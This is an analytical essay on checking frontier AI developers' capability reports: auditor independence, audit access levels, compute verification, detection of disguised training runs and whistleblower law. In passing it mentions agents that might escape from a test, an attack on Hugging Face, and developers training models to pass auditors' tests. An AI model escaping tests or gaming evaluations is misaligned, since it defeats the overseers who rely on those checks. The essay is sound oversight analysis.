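In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Private firms audited many of them, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind.

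Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't replace it.
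- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

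Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Auditors had put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, which suggests that the auditors' readings didn't cluster there because plants were aiming just below the limit to save money. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

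The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an accurate report. The size of the reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

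### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee or the back-checks. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. Some parts might also fail on their own. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned.

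The evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately on plants under the old system if they had recently had a surprise back-check there, which suggests the risk of a back-check matters in itself.

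Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at plants that didn't choose or pay them, so the difference wasn't merely due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They also warn that the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The reform didn't persuade more plants to take part, and roughly three in ten filed no audit in a given year under either system, although the regulator could close a plant for that.

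### How outsiders test frontier models now

Frontier developers have more freedom than Gujarat's plants did, because SB 53 doesn't require them to hire an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The rest worked under confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence when these evaluators tested, what they examined and what they published.

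Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some evaluators now had days instead of weeks to test a new model. Testers often had to share one connection to the model that capped their requests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can therefore still depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

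Even the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack had such limits. The investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

The auditors due by the end of December under the White House accord will have a steadier role, but the developers they audit will choose them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the auditors will assess whether a developer's internal controls work and give their findings to an independent committee of its board. The committee may protect an auditor from an angry executive, but it is still part of the company being audited. An auditor could also find that a developer monitors its models well but never check whether the developer's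 published scores are right.

The US government tests some models itself. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, agencies are developing a classified test of hacking ability. Participating developers are to give the government up to 30 days' access to any model that meets the test's threshold before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. The federal government funds these centres and restricts their outside work, so they wouldn't depend on developers for money.

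Access is compulsory only in Europe. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or deeper access, including to the source code. Its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could be an early test of that power. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list Meta among the companies that hadn't signed.

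### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who can only send questions to a model sees nothing but its answers. If the model refuses to help with a virus, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the reply. The auditor also can't tell whether customers will get the same version, or whether the company got a higher score on another test.

To check a capability report, an auditor would need a version of the model without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and enough time and computing power to elicit its best performance. It would also need the developer's test logs, records of the developer's computing use, and interviews with staff. The developer should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, or it could train the next model to pass them.

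Good tests can be expensive even with full access. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder hacking test would need serious, unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

To measure how much different resources help an auditor, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how large each auditor was, how many queries it could make and how much of a model's inner workings it could see. In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and seeing inside the model was decisive in catching this. In another, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, and extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model.

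Both tasks used small, simple models, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. But they suggest that outside queries can work fairly well when the developer is honest and much less well when it manipulates the evidence, which is when an audit matters most.

Auditors in other fields say how far readers can rely on their conclusions. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), an auditor without a minimum level of access can offer only "limited" assurance, not "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI:

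| Level | Length and access | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internals, samples of test logs, computing records, interviews | Carelessness, selective use of favourable results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
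| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

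Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought the third level might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The first level is too weak to catch misreports because the auditor largely takes the company's word. It would probably miss a company that tested its model twice and published only the lower score. An auditor at the second level could find the other test if the company kept a record of it and the sample included that record. Money shouldn't be the obstacle, since third-level audits of ten developers at an assumed $5 million each would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

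### Public testers under political pressure

A government evaluator depends on a budget and political support rather than on developers' fees. The main American one is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says the White House's role in the centre has grown. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

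In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to that report, the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

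None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result. People who favour the closer relationship argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and money, and it needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, his successor resigned a few months later, and the centre has had no permanent director since.

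However, the administration wants American companies to lead in AI and has trusted them to police themselves, so an alarming result could embarrass it. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Without those reports, outsiders can't check whether officials have softened a finding. Publishing them regularly, even with sensitive details removed, would make the centre much more credible. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more than most public testers, though still a limited amount.

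### An industry body

The White House is also considering letting companies supervise themselves collectively. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation writes rules for its members, usually under some government supervision. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is one example.

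An industry body could pay higher salaries than the government and revise its rules faster. It could also collect fees from all its members and assign their auditors, so that no developer chose its own. But the members would share an interest in lenient tests, and if they controlled the body, they would in effect choose the auditors together. The largest members might also write rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

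Brundage and colleagues prefer a body modelled on the American board that Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The body could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold many of its board seats. Without similar safeguards, a self-regulatory organisation would make auditors independent of individual developers but not of the industry as a whole.

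### Comparing the designs

| Design | Independence | Competence | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires and pays | Weak, because the auditor wants the next contract | Can be high, since the developer can pick specialists who know its systems | Few outsiders see trade secrets, but bad findings may also stay hidden | Audit fee only |
| Pooled fee and random assignment | Strong, if developers don't control the pool | Depends on every auditor in the pool being qualified | Auditors may see the secrets of several rivals | Audit fee, administration and back-checks |
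| Government inspectors | Strong against developers, weaker against politicians | Public salaries make experts hard to hire and keep | Used to handling classified material, but may publish little | Public money: $10 million a year in the US, about £66 million in the UK |
| Licensed private auditors | Moderate, because the auditor can lose its licence but still wants to keep the client | Licensing sets a minimum standard | An auditor that leaks can lose its licence | Audit fee and an oversight body |

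A regulator could combine the last three designs by licensing private auditors, paying and assigning them through a pool, and having government testers back-check their work. That would keep the most important features of the Gujarat reform while using private expertise. Licensing alone would leave the main conflict of interest in place, as it did in Gujarat, where auditors were already certified.

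Brundage and colleagues also want private auditors to do most audits under government oversight, but they don't recommend a particular way to pay for them, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. One option they discuss is payment by insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. That could work for ordinary accidents but seems less suitable for a catastrophe, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit.

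A pool would also help with auditors' shortage of possible clients, a problem specific to frontier AI. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor that divided its work equally among the six companies in the White House accord would get 17% of its fees from each.

### Whether there are enough auditors

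One objection to assigning auditors at random is that too few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had at most about 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for random assignment than the system could use, but the state already had dozens of certified audit firms.

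The shortage of qualified auditors limits how many audits can take place more than it limits who assigns them, because six companies need six audits whoever chooses the auditors. If three teams are qualified to audit a developer, random assignment gives the developer its favourite only a third of the time, and the developer can't punish a strict team by dropping it. Even if only one team is qualified, a central fund and a fixed term would protect that team from dismissal. We can't tell from the Gujarat results how well the fund and fixed term would work without random assignment, but they would remove much of the auditor's reason to please the client.

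A regulator could also spread the available expertise further by assigning only the lead auditor at random and letting the lead hire specialists in biology or hacking. University researchers could join after extra training. Many AI experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. Since a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems, each assignment could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex businesses.

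Back-checks need more adjustment. With six audits a year, back-checking 20% of them would cover about one company, so repeating 20% of the tests within every audit would be better. The results would also be harder to interpret than pollution readings, because they depend on elicitation. If auditors' pay depended on matching the back-checker's score, they might copy its methods, including its mistakes.

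The back-checker could instead run each test twice. It would first use the auditor's exact settings, to check that the auditor did what it reported, and then try to get a higher score by any method. The auditor should lose money if the first run doesn't match its report, but not if the second run scores higher, unless the back-checker repeatedly beats its scores by a wide margin. This would take far fewer people than a full set of government audits, so a testing centre as small as CAISI might realistically be able to do it, if it published its findings.

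## Checking reports against outside records and employees

Auditors work mostly with material that the developer gives them. A regulator can also check the developer's report against records that someone else holds, such as a cloud company's bills. Employees are another source, because they may know about a test that the developer left out.

### The Danish tax experiment

The strongest evidence for cross-checks comes from tax. In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax authority directly what they have paid people. For other income, such as a plumber's earnings from private customers, the authority relies mainly on what the person declares. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) compared the two kinds of income in a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed tax returns. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of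 them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The auditors found that people had concealed less than 1% of the income that someone else also reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that others also reported, because people already declared almost all of it. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes evade little tax mainly because they can't, and less because they don't want to.

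The experiment randomised the audits and letters, but not who had which kind of income. Self-employed people may be more willing to cheat than employees, which would exaggerate the effect of outside reporting. But auditors can miss cash payments, so the true figure for self-reported income may be above 40%. Neither problem seems large enough to explain such a wide gap.

Cross-checks work well for wages partly because an employer has little reason to help its staff hide them. It deducts wages from its taxable profit, so understating them would raise its tax bill. It also reports the exact figure that the tax authority wants to check. Both conditions are weaker for AI, because a cloud company wants to keep the developer as a customer, and its bills record computing use, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

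### Which records could contradict a developer

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Cloud companies | How many chips a developer rented, and for how long | How capable the resulting model is |
| Chip purchases | Chip makers and distributors | The most computing a developer could do | Whether it used the chips for training |
| Electricity use | Utilities and grid operators | When a data centre ran, and how hard | What work the chips were doing |
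| Satellite images | Imaging companies and governments | The size of a data centre and its cooling equipment | Which chips are inside, and who uses them |
| Customer results | Customers and outside testers | What a released model can do in practice | What unreleased models can do, or what the developer knew |
| Securities filings | Securities regulators and the public | Spending on computing, and large contracts | Which model the money paid for |

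Most of these records give an upper limit on computing, and the limit can be very loose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, mentions Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. If they averaged 40% of that, together they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in just over eight days. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips could therefore conclude that Meta was able to train a model that reached the threshold, but not that it had done so.

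Spending figures have the same weakness. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 860,000 chips, which could perform roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP a month at the speed in the Meta example. Anthropic could use all of it either to train models or to answer customers' questions.

Customer results are the only record in the table that directly concerns capability. If a company reported that its model rarely finished a day's programming work while thousands of customers were using it for that, a regulator would have good reason to ask about the company's tests. But customer results provide little evidence about the abilities that worry regulators most. Few customers have a legitimate reason to ask a model for help with a biological weapon, and the model's safeguards should stop those who try.

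### Checking a declared amount of compute

Erben and colleagues distinguish between verifying the amount of compute a developer has declared and verifying that the developer hasn't left out a training run. A regulator may want to do either.

For the first task, the regulator can compare the size-based and hardware-based estimates of compute. These can differ by a factor of up to two even when the developer is honest. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference by a factor of more than ten as implausible and therefore as evidence of a breach. If the factor is between two and ten, the regulator would have reason to question the developer but could not prove a breach.

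Electricity use can provide a third estimate. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and its data centre used 40 gigawatt-hours during the training run. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, a kilowatt-hour is enough for about 10^18 FLOP. The data centre could then have performed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the declared amount. The developer would have to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause, such as other work in the same building.

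Comparing the developer's own figures with each other is better at catching mistakes than at catching fraud, because a developer could falsify them all consistently. An electricity figure is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from the utility.

Cloud companies could also supply independent figures. They already collect data on customers' workloads for billing and maintenance, and could use it to judge whether a customer was probably training a large model and to estimate its maximum size. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission would need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to prove that they have complied. Compliant developers could then distinguish themselves from the rest, as Grossman's honest apple sellers do. However, a developer that doesn't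 use an outside cloud company would have no such data.

A regulator could also check a released model's declared training compute against its performance. More compute tends to improve test results fairly predictably, so a model that does much better than its declared compute suggests deserves a closer look. This is useful for spot checks but can't prove that a declaration is false, because better training methods also improve results.

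### Looking for undeclared training runs

An undeclared run is harder to find because regulators have no reported figure to check. Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of computing, much as banks identify account holders to prevent money laundering. They also suggest that regulators keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners, based on public announcements, compulsory disclosure and chip makers' sales records.

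President Biden's revoked executive order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP a second. At 40% of its peak, such a cluster would reach the EU's threshold in about three days and California's in about a month. A list of these clusters would therefore include most of the places where a company could quickly train a frontier model. The list would be fairly short because few companies own that much hardware.

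Satellite images and energy data could reveal undeclared computing clusters. They would be weaker evidence than the satellite readings of Chinese power stations, which measured the pollutant itself, because a picture of a data centre doesn't show whether a training run is happening inside. Erben and colleagues consider such monitoring intrusive and suggest keeping it as a last resort for developers suspected of persistent fraud.

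Chips that logged their own activity for inspectors could show what a data centre was doing and how much computing it did. However, the technology isn't ready, and a complete system would need cooperation from governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

### Detecting compute structuring

A developer might also try to make one large training run look like something else. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, ask whether cloud companies could recognise a run that a customer had divided or disguised. They make five assumptions:

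- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- Those companies can record how much computing a job uses, how fast it runs and how much data moves between machines, without reading the customer's code.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share key facts about large jobs with each other or with a central authority.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

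Under the proposal, a cloud company sorts jobs into training, possible training and other work. When in doubt, it treats a job as possible training, because an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed training run. The system then analyzes all of a customer's possible training jobs together. If jobs follow one another, or run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, it adds them up. A customer whose total computing or combined speed exceeds a limit gets an inspection.

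The fifth assumption lets the system ignore small customers. To use 10^26 FLOP in three years, a developer must average about 10^18 FLOP a second, which takes about 2,600 chips at the speed used above. A developer with fewer chips would need longer. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds a year, so after three years a competitor could match the finished model with about 1/27 of the compute. A run that slow would give regulators time to react, and the resulting model would be well behind the leaders.

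Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They base this on reasoning about different scenarios and haven't tested the method on real frontier training. They note that it could fail if developers learn to train a frontier model at several sites that exchange almost no data. In the experiments they cite, researchers had reduced this exchange about 500-fold, but only for models far smaller than frontier models.

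Sharing records may be a more immediate difficulty. Cloud companies already collect much of the information, but they would need to share it with each other and across national borders, including between the United States and China. Otherwise, when a training run is split among several companies, each would see only its own part.

The proposal is weakest for developers that own their data centres. Erben and colleagues point out that a cloud company's records are a weaker check when the company is closely connected to the developer or is the same business. Google trains models in its own data centres, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which runs data centres. These developers resemble the self-employed people in the Danish experiment, who had no separate employer reporting their income.

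SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic with computing capacity under contract, is in a position closer to an employee's. It knows how much capacity it supplies, and it owns a rival developer, so it has less reason than most suppliers to protect Anthropic. But it also earns about $15 billion a year from the contract. If a developer uses its own data centers, a regulator would have to rely on utilities and chip makers, which know less about what the chips are doing. Google also designs many of its own chips, although outside factories make them.

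### Who exposes corporate fraud

None of these records would reveal that a company had tested its model twice and published only the lower score, but the employees who ran the tests could.

Before Dyck, Morse and Zingales used Andersen's collapse to estimate hidden fraud, they studied who exposes fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%. They credited whoever started the process of exposure, so they attribute Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower.

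Employees can discover a fraud in the course of their normal work, whereas an outside investigator has to search for it. But employees who report fraud risk retaliation. About 45% of the employees who exposed a fraud did so anonymously. In 82% of the cases where employees gave their names, they said they were forced out of their jobs or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

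Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such claims are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries, and those who won rewards received an average of $46.7 million. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other features of the industries. Healthcare could still differ in ways they didn't measure, and the study covers only frauds that somebody discovered. Heemin Lee later compared companies under different state laws and found that rewards can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*

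Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Their data ended only two years later, so this is weak evidence that protection doesn't work, but it suggests that protection alone may not persuade many people to come forward.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. If California paid the same share as the False Claims Act, its maximum fine of $1 million would yield $150,000 to $300,000, much less than an AI researcher can lose. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. A share of a large European fine could easily exceed such a loss, but a reward of hundreds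 of millions of dollars might also attract speculative accusations.

### What California protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text reprinted by AGORA, they may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and it may not use a contract to stop them from reporting.

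Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Each month they must update the person who made a report, and each quarter they must tell officers and directors about reports, except anyone a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

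That rule matters because employers can usually offer another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't tell from these statements which account is right.

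Other employees have some protection too. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general employment law lets any employee report a suspected violation to the authorities, and SB 53 makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk a violation. An engineer who doesn't work on safety, but knows that the company published a biology score and left out a higher one, would therefore be protected if they told the attorney general.

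Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. Under SB 53, only "covered employees" can do so, and LawAI notes that this term could include much of a company's staff or just its safety team. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and few people could say with confidence that a newly discovered ability posed a risk of that size. If an OpenAI employee had warned the state in June that agents might escape from a test, the warning might not have qualified, since the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody.

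The act does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in the late amendments that also cut the maximum fine, according to the California Assembly's analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who complains that the final text covers "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". The act also does not protect outside evaluators, who depend on developers for access.

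The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit could cost the company more, since a court can award damages, and the court can also order it to stop retaliating, but the employee would have to bring the case.

According to LawAI, New York's general employment law is broader because it covers contractors and dangers to even one person. In the EU, an existing directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

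### Bills in Congress

No single federal law protects all American whistleblowers, and most federal protections for private employees cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. These employees wouldn't have to identify a broken law or predict 50 deaths. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's and note that federal law has applied it to government employees for decades.

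In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so those votes did not settle whether the amendment would become law. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

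Federal legislation could also weaken existing protections for employees. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws temporarily. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed either bill without equivalent protections, employees in California might lose some of the protections they have now.

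### What the 2026 resignations revealed

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had quit OpenAI. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quoted him calling OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

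Coxon's resignation had a quick political effect. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the resignation was the main motive for a safety bill that senators from both parties were negotiating.

These statements are evidence that well-informed people had lost confidence in their employers, but not that the employers had misreported capabilities. Neither man appears to have publicly identified a false capability report. A company with a poor safety culture could still publish accurate scores, or accurately describe risks that its own staff found unacceptable.

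Robinson's departure is more relevant than most because someone who led the writing of safety reports probably knows which results the company left out, who objected and how the wording changed between drafts. An investigator could ask him about particular tests and then look for the records. His public criticism can't replace those answers. His silence about specific results doesn't clear OpenAI either, since he may have had nothing to reveal or may have felt bound by confidentiality. SB 53 protects employees who take such details to the attorney general, but not those who take them to a newspaper.

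### How two weak checks combine

A regulator can catch more false reports by combining imperfect sources. Suppose that comparing a false report with outside records has a 30% chance of exposing it, and that an employee has a 40% chance of exposing it. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%.

The combined chance is lower if both checks fail for the same reason. Suppose that in half of all false reports, the company ran the revealing test in a small, secretive team and kept no record that others could see. Neither check catches those reports. To keep the same averages, the checks must catch 60% and 80% of the other half, and together they catch 92% of it. That is 46% of all false reports.

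The difference affects how large a penalty has to be. For a lie worth $20 million, when the company keeps its gain after being caught, the figures are:

| Checks in use | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Outside records only | 30% | $67 million |
| Employees only | 40% | $50 million |
| Both, independent | 58% | $34 million |
| Both, with the same blind spot in half of cases | 46% | $43 million |
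| Both, but records catch only what employees would also catch | 40% | $50 million |

Using more checks also produces more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag about 5% of honest reports, together they will flag almost 10%. Acting only when both checks flag a report would cut false alarms to 0.25%, but the regulator would then catch just 12% of false reports. A regulator would do better to open an inquiry when either check flags a report and require stronger evidence before imposing a fine.

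A regulator adding a second check should look for one with different weaknesses from the first. Satellite images add little to electricity records from the same data centre, since neither shows what the chips were doing. An employee who worked on the training run could explain that, and might also know how well the model performed in its tests.
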